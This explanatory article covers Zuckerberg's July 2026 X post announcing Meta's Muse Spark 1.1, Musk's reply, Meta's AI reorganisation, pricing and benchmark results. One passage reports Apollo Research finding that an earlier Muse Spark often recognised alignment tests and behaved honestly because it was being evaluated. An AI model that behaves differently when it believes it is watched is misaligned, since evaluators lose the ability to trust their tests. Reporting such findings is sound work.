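# Mark Zuckerberg's July 2026 return to X to announce Muse Spark 1.1, and Elon Musk's response

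## Zuckerberg, Musk and their rival companies before 2026

On 9 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted on X for the first time in about three years. Elon Musk controls X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Zuckerberg used the post to announce an AI model, Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta's first paid service for software developers. Musk, whose own AI company had released a rival model the day before, replied "Jinx" and later remarked that the post had reached 12 million views "for free".

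Some reporters treated the announcement as product news. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) led with Meta's claim that the model outperformed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the best-known American AI developers. Others focused on Zuckerberg's decision to post on X, as in *Zuckerberg returns to X after 3 years to announce Muse Spark 1.1* (Sunil, 2026). The choice was strange because Zuckerberg and Musk are competitors who each control a social network and a company that builds AI models.

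### Who owns what

Zuckerberg founded Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, a text-based network it launched in July 2023 as a rival to Twitter. Its newest AI models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division led by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), the division grew out of a multibillion-dollar overhaul of Meta's AI work, and in April 2026 it released its first model, Muse Spark.

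Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. His AI startup, xAI, which makes the Grok models, was a separate company until it acquired X's parent company on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite business, then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX gives those dates in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before a planned public share sale. It describes both acquisitions as transactions between entities under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the companies on both sides.

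The second deal had financial as well as technical reasons. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) mentions plans for data centres in orbit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI owed billions of dollars and earned little, and that much of what it earned came from Musk's other businesses, while SpaceX had lucrative government contracts and a growing satellite network.

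Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, belongs to the same corporate group as X, which has about 550 million users by Social Media Today's reading of the SpaceX filings. SpaceX planned two classes of shares, one with a single vote per share and one with ten, and expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes once the sale was complete. So when Zuckerberg announced a Meta model on X, he brought readers to a network whose owner sells a competing model, even though he could have announced it on his own text network.

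### The terms

Both companies sell models, which are programs that produce text, computer code or images in response to a request. A model consists, for practical purposes, of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train the model instead of writing out rules for how it answers. During training, computers adjust the numbers until the model's output fits the patterns in an enormous collection of examples.

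Models handle text in tokens. A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *祖克柏回歸X宣布Muse Spark 1.1 引爆AI價格戰* (2026), defines a token as the smallest unit of information that a model processes. In English, it is often a piece of a word. Developers usually charge customers per million tokens, with a higher price for the tokens the model produces than for those the customer sends. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices, sending the model a 10,000-token document and receiving a 2,000-token summary would have cost ten cents, five for the document and five for the summary.

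Most people use AI models through a chat app. A business that wants to build a model into its own product needs an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers, usually for a fee. An online shop's customer-service page, for example, might send each question to a model this way without the shopper learning whose model it is. Meta introduced its own API, the Meta Model API, in July 2026.

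Nearly all the coverage of Muse Spark 1.1 used the word "agentic". iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Returned to X After 3 Years* (2026) defines it as the ability to carry out tasks with several steps, beyond answering questions. An agentic model asked to fix a program can read the relevant files, change the code, run a test, look at the error message and try again. Hürriyet Daily News' *Meta chases OpenAI, Anthropic with new AI coding app* notes that a person often still supervises the work or makes the final decision. Because every step uses more tokens, such a task can cost many times as much as a single question. 蕃新聞 reported that some large companies, including Uber and Walmart, had already begun to limit their employees' use of tokens, which helps explain why a low price was worth announcing.

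Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's apps or API, so the developer can charge for every use. Meta had built its reputation in AI on Llama, a family of open-weight models, and *Life After Llama* describes the closed Muse Spark as a pivot away from that strategy. The change gave Zuckerberg much more to sell on X. Reporters often call the Llama models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact, since a company can publish a model's parameters without releasing its training data.

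### The account @finkd

The fact-checking site Snopes confirms that the X account @finkd belongs to Zuckerberg. On 18 January 2012 he posted a message asking people to tell their members of Congress to be "pro-internet", according to Khaleej Times. Wikipedia and other websites had gone dark that day to protest two anti-piracy bills. He then posted nothing for almost eleven and a half years, during which Musk bought the network.

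Threads brought Zuckerberg back to Twitter. Meta launched the app on Wednesday 5 July 2023, at a bad moment for Twitter. Since taking over, Musk had cut thousands of jobs and loosened the rules on what people could post, and he had just set a limit, which he called temporary, on how many posts a user could read in a day. *Mark Zuckerberg posts first tweet in 11 years* (Chan, 2023) described Threads as the most potent threat yet to Musk's network. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that there should be a public conversation app with more than a billion people on it, and that Twitter had had its chance. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says Elon Musk has blown his chance* (Royle, 2023), he also wanted Threads to stay friendly as it grew, and said Twitter's failure to do so was one reason it had never done as well as he thought it should.

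Zuckerberg said Threads had 10 million sign-ups in seven hours and 30 million within about a day. Joining took very little effort because people could use their existing Instagram accounts and bring their followers along, and the sign-up figures don't show how many people came back. Still, no other challenger had come close. Bluesky, the alternative from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, had 375,000 downloads from Apple's app store in its first two months.

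Hours after Threads launched, Zuckerberg used his dormant Twitter account, @finkd, to post a picture of two identical Spider-Men pointing at each other, without a caption. The picture is a popular meme taken from a 1967 cartoon in which a villain impersonates the hero. Zuckerberg appeared to be making fun of how closely Threads resembled Twitter, and reporters at the time took it that way. Prakash (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Linda Yaccarino are in a war of words*, pointed out that he had not used the tweet to publicise the app. The tweet included no link or product name. He kept his serious messages about Threads on Threads itself, whereas in July 2026 he used X to announce Muse Spark 1.1.

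### The quarrel with Musk

Musk and Zuckerberg were already feuding when Threads launched. *Elon Musk mocks Mark Zuckerberg's July 4 video* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) suggests that the bad feeling may date back to 2016, when a SpaceX rocket exploded on its launch pad with a satellite aboard that Facebook planned to use. In June 2023 Musk proposed a cage fight. Zuckerberg agreed at first but later called it off, saying that Musk would not confirm a date.

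Musk responded to Threads by saying he preferred attacks by strangers on Twitter to the "false happiness of hide-the-pain Instagram". Royle places this remark before the Spider-Man picture and Prakash places it after, so it is unclear which was a response to the other. Twitter soon threatened to sue Meta, accusing it of poaching Twitter employees and using Twitter's trade secrets to build a "copycat" app. Musk wrote that competition was fine but cheating was not. Linda Yaccarino, then Twitter's chief executive, responded more mildly, saying that people often imitated Twitter but could never duplicate its community.

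In an interview that September, Zuckerberg called Musk "polarizing" and doubted that X would reach its full potential on its current path, although The Washington Times (2023) reported that he also saw some promise in the takeover. Musk kept taunting him on X. In May 2024, the day after Zuckerberg's fortieth birthday, Musk complained that he had offered to fight "any place, any time, any rules" and heard nothing back. When Zuckerberg published a video that July of himself riding a hydrofoil in a tuxedo, with a beer and an American flag, Musk wished him continued fun on his yachts and said he preferred to work.

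Despite their public insults, Zuckerberg and Musk had at least a private line of communication and some business in common by the end of March 2026. An article of 31 March, listed on Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg* page, reported on court records in which the two men texted each other about a joint bid for OpenAI and about DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort that Musk had led. These texts make their friendly exchange on X in July 2026 less surprising than it would seem from the cage fight alone.

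### How long the silence lasted

Reports of the 2026 post differ slightly on how long Zuckerberg had been away from X. Some give nearly three years and others more than three, depending on which earlier post they count as his last.

Most reports identify the Spider-Man picture as Zuckerberg's previous post. It is dated 6 July 2023, although it was still the evening of 5 July in the United States. MobileSyrup's count of 4,187 days since his January 2012 message also runs to 6 July. The gap to 9 July 2026 is three years and three days, or three years and four days by the American date, so "more than three years" is correct.

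One report instead dates Zuckerberg's previous post to just after Twitter became X. Fortune covered the new name and logo on 24 July 2023, more than two weeks after the picture. Counting from that day, the gap is two years, eleven months and fifteen days, so "nearly three years" would be the right phrase.

The picture is more likely to be Zuckerberg's last post before his return. Several newsrooms reproduced it at the time, with its date and the account's name, and no comparable record has surfaced of a post by him after the renaming. Stray posts from that month also warrant some scepticism because people were faking them, including a screenshot from the same feud that Snopes debunked. The report may have confused two events of July 2023, the launch of Threads and the end of the Twitter name. If Zuckerberg did post just after the renaming and has since deleted the post, the gap would be only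 about three weeks shorter.

If this dating is right, Zuckerberg did not reply on X to any of the taunts Musk posted there in 2024. His "return to X" in July 2026 was his first post since the site was renamed, as it was still called Twitter when he left three years earlier.

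## Meta's AI effort from Llama 4 to the week of the launch

When Zuckerberg offered software developers a paid model in July 2026, many still remembered Llama 4, the open-weight model family Meta had released in April 2025. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics widely panned it as a dud. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported promising results on those tests but said the models struggled with very long texts. But a dispute over a ranking hurt Meta the most.

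### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta promoted Maverick, a Llama 4 model, with its score on the website LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Maverick's rating of 1417 placed it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*. That would have been a remarkable result for a model anyone could download.

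But that rating belonged to an "experimental" Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, said Meta should have made clear that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. The Decoder reports that the tuned model's answers in those contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the ordinary Maverick, which came out below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were already fairly old. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a post by an X user who found it in 32nd place.

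Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's fault was not saying that the score didn't apply to the free model. Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, flatly denied it in a post on X. Even if Zuckerberg was silent on X, his AI executives were already using it to answer AI researchers.

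*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, counts 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard in the same period. LMArena let companies test many variants without publishing all of them. Ratings depend partly on luck, so even 27 identical copies of a model would receive somewhat different scores, and a company that publishes only the highest score will tend to overstate its model's quality.

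Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, later left Meta to found a startup. As he was leaving, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had little reason to be tactful, but Kahn also reports that Meta eventually admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because choosing the version that scores best on each test is different from training on the answers. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

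### Starting again under Wang

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a startup that supplies data for AI development. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. As part of the deal, Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, became Meta's first chief AI officer. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) dates Zuckerberg's announcement of Meta Superintelligence Labs to the same month.

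Zuckerberg and Wang then recruited researchers from rival laboratories. Kahn writes that some of the pay packages reportedly ran into the hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares, and that Meta committed hundreds of billions more to computing infrastructure. In March 2026, a month before the new laboratory's first release, Meta set up a separate group for applied AI engineering under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, rather than to Wang. An internal memo described the group's job as building a "data engine" to improve Meta's models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging in case Wang's longer-term research was slow to produce anything useful. Weiss adds that the repeated changes left employees disoriented and that some found the new group's data collection mind-numbing.

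The new laboratory also changed what Meta offered outside developers. They had been free to build on Llama, but Muse Spark was closed and Meta at first offered little access to it, so most of them couldn't build with the company's best model. However, Wang said in July that an open version of Muse Spark was in development, according to 蕃新聞, and in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

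### The first Muse Spark

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in two posts. The newsroom version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model "purpose-built for Meta's products", designed to be small and fast, with larger models to follow. It was Meta's first reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in steps before answering. The technical version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

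In Meta's own tests, the model came close behind the leaders. Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did better on HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to medical questions, where it scored 42.8%, slightly above GPT-5.4 and far above the other two. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its health training data. A separate "Contemplating" mode, which runs several agents on a problem at once, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Kahn thought the scores seemed to make Meta competitive again, but only if independent experts could confirm them, and he reminded readers of what had happened with Llama 4.

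The safety tests raised another doubt about laboratory results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a nearly finished version and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had yet observed. In its written reasoning, the model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap", a test of whether it would misbehave, and concluded that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. A model that can spot a test may behave differently outside one. Meta investigated and found early signs of an effect on a small number of alignment tests, none of which concerned hazardous abilities. It decided the finding was no reason to hold back the release.

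Meta admitted in the technical post that it was still investing in areas with "current performance gaps, such as long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". The new model was therefore behind in the tasks software developers were most likely to want it for.

Few programmers could try Muse Spark in their own software anyway, because Meta offered the API only to selected partners, in a private preview. In Kahn's view, that made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's competitors. Muse Spark ran in the Meta AI app and on its website, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks. When Meta updated its newsroom post on 12 May, the additions were again for consumers, including spoken conversations and searches of Facebook Marketplace.

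This made some sense for a company that depends on advertising. Constellation Research's *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026) observed that Meta's AI was, for now, earning money through better products and advertising. Investors seemed content, and Meta's shares rose 6% on the day, Bloomberg Law reported. But none of that brought in fees from other companies, which rivals were already collecting.

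Zuckerberg announced the April model on Threads. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes his post, which said the Muse family would come to include "new open source models". In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) had already listed his Threads profile, Facebook page and Instagram account, but not his X account, among the channels it used to give investors important information.

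Zuckerberg announced two versions of Muse Spark three months apart, the first on his own network in April and the second on Musk's X in July. The April announcement mainly described an improvement to apps that billions of people already used, but by July he also had an API to sell.

### The week before the launch

In May, Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to AI teams. Zuckerberg conceded errors in the overhaul in a memo to employees and promised them as much stability as he could, according to Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*.

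Zuckerberg went further at an internal meeting on Thursday 2 July, one week before his post on X. In a recording that Reuters heard, he said the development of agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" (Paul and Rozen, *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*). He also said that Meta's bets on its new structure had not paid off yet, and that the reorganisation had been less "clean" than it could have been.

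Zuckerberg made the remark about agents while explaining why Meta had reorganised when it did. Early in the year, he said, his executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. His disappointment seems to have covered agents in general, including other companies', as well as the savings Meta had hoped to get from them. 蕃新聞 links to headlines that present the remark more narrowly, as an admission that Meta's own AI development was behind schedule. The remark was still awkward because Meta launched a model for agentic work a week later.

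Forecasts put Meta's spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at up to $145 billion, which made it expensive to wait for returns. Zuckerberg told employees he expected more significant benefits within three to six months, or between early October and early January. Meta had hardly tried charging developers fees, which were one possible source of income.

On Tuesday 7 July Meta released Muse Image, the first image generator from Meta Superintelligence Labs, together with a video model. Weiss found the results impressive. But a feature in the Meta AI chatbot caused trouble by letting people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a generated picture. Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18, according to Fox 5 New York's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026). It included everyone else unless they opted out, and did not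 notify people when someone made a picture of them.

Privacy advocates and performers objected almost immediately. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quotes the advocacy group Public Citizen, which called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA, which wanted Meta to obtain clear consent first. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged her Instagram followers to turn the setting off. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, posted instructions for doing so on X on Thursday 9 July, the same day Zuckerberg returned to the network to promote a different Muse model.

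Wang told Axios that Meta was being "thoughtful" about what to do next. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the company dropped the feature on Friday 10 July, after three days, saying it had "missed the mark". No report quotes Zuckerberg or Meta as saying that he went to X to change the subject, though the timing might suggest it. Preparing a model and a paid service also takes longer than two days.

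### The release date of Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, its own model for coding and agentic work, in the same week. Most reports date the release to 8 July, the day before Zuckerberg's post, but one dates it to 9 July, the same day as the post. The order matters because Musk's "Jinx" was a joke about coincidence.

The earlier date, 8 July, is right. Singh's Reuters report from that day, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026), says that the company launched the model that Wednesday and that customers could use it immediately. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from the same day, describes it as "available today", and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* also gives 8 July. The Malaysian newspaper The Star carried the Reuters report on 9 July, so the later date may have come from a reprint or a difference in time zones. It can't refer to another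 stage of the release, because private testing at SpaceX and Tesla had begun in late June and SpaceXAI did not expect to offer the model in the European Union until mid-July.

SpaceXAI was competing for the same customers as Meta, from a similar position. It had trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, a popular coding tool. In June, SpaceX had said it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. Musk called the model "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Opus models, but said it was faster and cheaper. Axios noted that the company did not say Grok 4.5 beat the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's Grok app was also losing users, with average daily users down 28% since April, according to figures from the data firm Apptopia cited by PYMNTS.

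Zuckerberg posted a day after the release of Grok 4.5, a competing model. OpenAI had also scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6, its most advanced model, for Thursday 9 July, after the US government's security concerns delayed it in June. Meta opened its new service for developers the same day.

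## What Zuckerberg posted on 9 July 2026 and what Meta released

Zuckerberg announced Muse Spark 1.1 in three posts, which iPhone in Canada quotes. In the first, he introduced "a strong agentic and coding model at a very low price" and said it was available in the new Meta Model API and the Meta AI app. In the second, he wrote that the model was strongest at "agentic performance, tool use, and computer use", and that it could also keep track of very long tasks and hand parts of the work to other agents running at the same time.

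In the third post, Zuckerberg said the API let developers build with Muse Spark "for the first time". Partners in Meta's private preview had been able to do so since April, but developers in general had not. He said Meta's focus was "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text.

He ended with "More to come soon" and did not explain what he meant. Quartz reported that Meta was already training a next-generation model, internally named Watermelon. Zuckerberg and Wang acknowledged the model that week but gave no release date.

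Zuckerberg mentioned the low price twice in the posts without giving a figure, and he named no competitor. He was blunter about the price and competitors in a Bloomberg interview the same day.

### X, Threads or both

Axios' *X's enduring gravitational pull*, published later in July 2026, reports that Zuckerberg announced Muse Spark 1.1 on X and Threads simultaneously. Several outlets wrote instead that he had chosen Musk's network over his own. The News International's *Zuckerberg breaks 3-year silence on 'X' with surprise return* (2026), for example, says he went to X "rather than using Meta's own platforms".

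Axios is very probably right. Its article gives the years of Zuckerberg's two earlier posts, so its reporter had evidently looked into the account's history. Zuckerberg had also announced the first Muse Spark on Threads, so it would have been odd for him to skip his own network three months later. The other outlets saw his post on X, which was the news, and may have assumed that he had posted nowhere else.

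Meta published a long announcement and a guide for developers on its own websites, so the claim that Zuckerberg passed over Meta's own platforms would be wrong even without the Threads post. Only Axios reports the Threads post, and it does not quote it, so the wording may have differed from the posts on X. In July, unlike in April, Zuckerberg also posted on X.

### What the model can do

The "1M token context window" in Zuckerberg's second post is the amount of material the model can take into account at one time, enough for several long novels. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the exact limit as 1,048,576 tokens and the maximum length of a reply as 131,072 tokens. An agent needs a large context window because everything it reads and does during a task takes up space in it.

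A long job can fill even a window of that size. So Meta trained the model to condense its earlier work while keeping the steps needed later, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

The other agents in the second post are "sub-agents". SiliconANGLE's *Meta launches flagship Muse Spark 1.1 model with multi-agent upgrades* (2026) explains that a main agent usually draws up a plan and sub-agents carry out its instructions. If someone asks for a website, one sub-agent might write the server code while another designs the pages. This saves time, but the customer pays for every agent's tokens. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1 for both roles. As a sub-agent, it is supposed to stick to its assignment and refer decisions beyond its authority to the main agent.

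The developer guide *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) gives an example in which four agents running the same model turn a one-line idea into a working app. They act as a product manager, two programmers and a technical writer, and communicate only through comments on a shared task board. The product manager can question the user and settle disputes but cannot run code, so the others have to build the app. A person can read the comments afterwards to see who decided what.

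"Computer use" means operating ordinary software through the screen. The model receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, then checks the result in a new screenshot. In one of Meta's demonstrations, it finds Minesweeper on an unfamiliar desktop and plays it. In another, it picks usable pictures from a phone video of something a person wants to sell and fills in a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Because clicking through menus is slow, Meta also trained the model to write a short script when that would be quicker (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*).

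Meta chose these demonstrations, so they reveal little about how often the model fails. In one of them, de Paola and colleagues report that the model fixed all five bugs planted in a sample project, taking 7.6 turns on average. Fixing five known bugs in a small project is a much easier test than working on a company's own code.

Meta did not release the model's weights or disclose its number of parameters, design or training data, so outsiders can judge the model only by using it. Meta reported that it had tested the model for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it stayed "within safe margins" on all of them. Meta also claimed better resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can act on what it reads. The announcement does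 not discuss the evaluation awareness that Apollo Research found in April.

### The terms for developers

Anyone could use Muse Spark 1.1 for free in the Meta AI app by choosing its "Thinking" mode. Meta opened the API as a public preview for developers in the United States only. De Paola and colleagues call it "self-serve", but Quartz reports that developers, apart from some early partners, had to join a waitlist. New accounts received $20 of credit.

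Meta also kept the model off OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, so anyone who wanted Muse Spark 1.1 had to go to Meta directly.

Meta built the API to accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, so developers who were given access could switch easily. A developer whose program called an OpenAI model could keep the code and change the web address, access key and model name. This compatibility helps a newcomer win customers, but it also makes leaving just as easy.

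Replit and Cline, which make coding tools, and the document-storage company Box had early access, and Meta published praise from all three. Cline's chief executive, Saoud Rizwan, praised the model's price, which he said made it "viable to run real coding workloads at scale". Companies choose which endorsements to publish, so these are weaker evidence than outside tests, but Rizwan's shows that Meta wanted customers to notice the price.

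By August, the American restriction had ended. Meta was advertising "expanded global access" on its developer site, though it still described the service as a public preview. It had also moved on to Muse Spark 1.3.

### Prices

Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that the pricing would be "very aggressive and attractive", and Wang used the same words to CNBC, so the phrase was probably prepared. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. A day earlier, SpaceXAI had offered Grok 4.5 at $2 and $6, which briefly made it the cheapest model close to the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic*.

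Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 while making repairs in a large codebase. With Muse Spark 1.1, the reading costs $2.50 and the writing $0.85, or $3.35 in total. With Grok 4.5, the reading costs $4.00 and the writing $1.20, or $5.20 in total. The table adds three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives only the output price, so the last column counts only the writing.

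| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 | $3.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $2.00 | $6.00 | $5.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | $30.00 | more than $6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | $50.00 | more than $10.00 |

Writing the 200,000 tokens alone with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 would therefore cost more than the whole job with Grok 4.5. Bloomberg put Meta's prices at roughly 25% of those of the top OpenAI and Anthropic models. Compared with Claude Opus 4.8, Meta's price is exactly 25% for input, 17% for output, and 22% for the whole job.

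The comparison makes Meta's price look slightly better than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell smaller models for less than their flagships. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was cheaper than Muse Spark 1.1, so Meta's offer was unusual only if its model performed nearly as well as the best models.

Meta also set prices for cached input and web searches, which both matter to anyone running agents. An agent often resends the same long text with each step, and Meta charged only $0.15 per million tokens for input it had already stored. If 1.5 million of the 2 million input tokens in the example were cached, the job would cost $1.70 instead of $3.35. Web searches cost an extra $2.50 per thousand.

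### Why a cheap token can be expensive

The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, and models differ widely in how many tokens they use for the same task. If Muse Spark 1.1 needed about 55% more tokens than Grok 4.5 for the repair job, the two would cost the same.

Reasoning makes the bill hard to predict. Meta charges for Muse Spark 1.1's reasoning tokens as output, which costs more than input, and a two-line answer may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning. Developers can set the model's reasoning effort from "minimal" to "xhigh", and de Paola and colleagues advise them to match the setting to the task. An agent that takes a wrong approach and has to start again also adds to the bill.

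For this reason, the research firm Artificial Analysis measures what models cost per task. Its Intelligence Index combines nine sets of economically useful tasks. On this index, Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per task at its highest effort, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Among models that scored at least as well, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less, at $0.21.

A tester at Vals AI, which evaluates models, was more enthusiastic. iPhone in Canada reports that he said Muse Spark 1.1 cost about a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and thought it cheaper than running a free model on one's own computers. The Artificial Analysis figures offer some support for this. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored the same as Muse Spark 1.1 on the index but cost more per task.

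### Meta's claims and outside tests

Meta's own scores needed checking after the Llama 4 affair. In *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity*, Siegler thought the early results were promising but advised readers to wait for others to verify them.

Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on twelve tests. By The Decoder's count, Opus 4.8 led on five, Muse Spark 1.1 on four and GPT-5.5 on three. Meta included tests that its model lost. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test whose validity OpenAI disputes, it reported 61.5 for Muse Spark 1.1 and 69.2 for Opus 4.8.

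However, Meta's choice of models for comparison made Muse Spark 1.1 look stronger. Weiss noted that Meta had not compared it with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it trailed Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard. Leaving out GPT-5.6 was partly excusable, because it went on general release the same day. Muse Spark 1.1 led Meta's comparison on JobBench, a test of professional office work, but with Fable 5 included it comes second, with 54.7% against 57.4%.

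Muse Spark 1.1's most striking result was on MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can complete tasks that require several software tools in succession. The model passed 88.1% of the tasks, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Fable 5 at 83.3%. This supports Zuckerberg's claim, quoted by Quartz, that the model's reasoning and tool use in agentic work were "state-of-the-art or very close to it". But Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake, runs MCP Atlas. That doesn't make the score wrong, but it means the test isn't a fully independent check.

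Artificial Analysis has no such tie, and its results were more modest. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna and two points below Claude Sonnet 5. *Meta Sparks A Price War* places it a tier below the best models in overall intelligence. On an index of coding agents, it scored 71.3, almost the same as Luna's 71.4 and slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash's 70.1. Each coding task cost about $1.40, among the lowest in the comparison, but took longer than with other models.

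The Vals AI tester, by contrast, found the model noticeably faster than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both observations may be correct, since a model can produce tokens quickly and still take a long time to finish if it produces very many.

Vals AI ranked Muse Spark 1.1 fourth overall. It ranked 36 places higher than its predecessor on a test of building applications, which suggests that Meta had fixed much of the coding weakness it admitted in April. On a test of legal work, Grok 4.5 held first place for about a day until Muse Spark 1.1 overtook it.

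The model also did well with human voters, placing sixth on the text leaderboard of Arena (formerly LMArena) with a rating of 1,490. Fable 5, with 1,505, and four versions of Claude Opus ranked higher, while GPT-5.6 Sol was just behind with 1,486. The gaps are tiny. By the usual formula for such ratings, Fable 5's 15-point lead means voters would prefer it to Muse Spark 1.1 about 52% of the time.

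Together, the outside tests put Muse Spark 1.1 close behind the leading models in general ability and among the best at using tools, at a much lower price than most of them. Zuckerberg made his boldest claim about Google, telling Bloomberg that this might be the first time he could remember that Meta's models were "better than all of the Google models". Muse Spark 1.1 did score higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on MCP Atlas and the coding index, but its coding lead was barely more than a point, and it was running at its highest setting while Gemini was at a medium one. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash about two weeks later.

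### The remark about margins

In the same interview, which Siegler quotes, Zuckerberg said some other labs' pricing was "very extreme and has very high margins". He thought Meta could offer intelligence at or near the highest level "at a much more affordable cost". Siegler compared this to the saying attributed to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that a competitor's margin was his opportunity.

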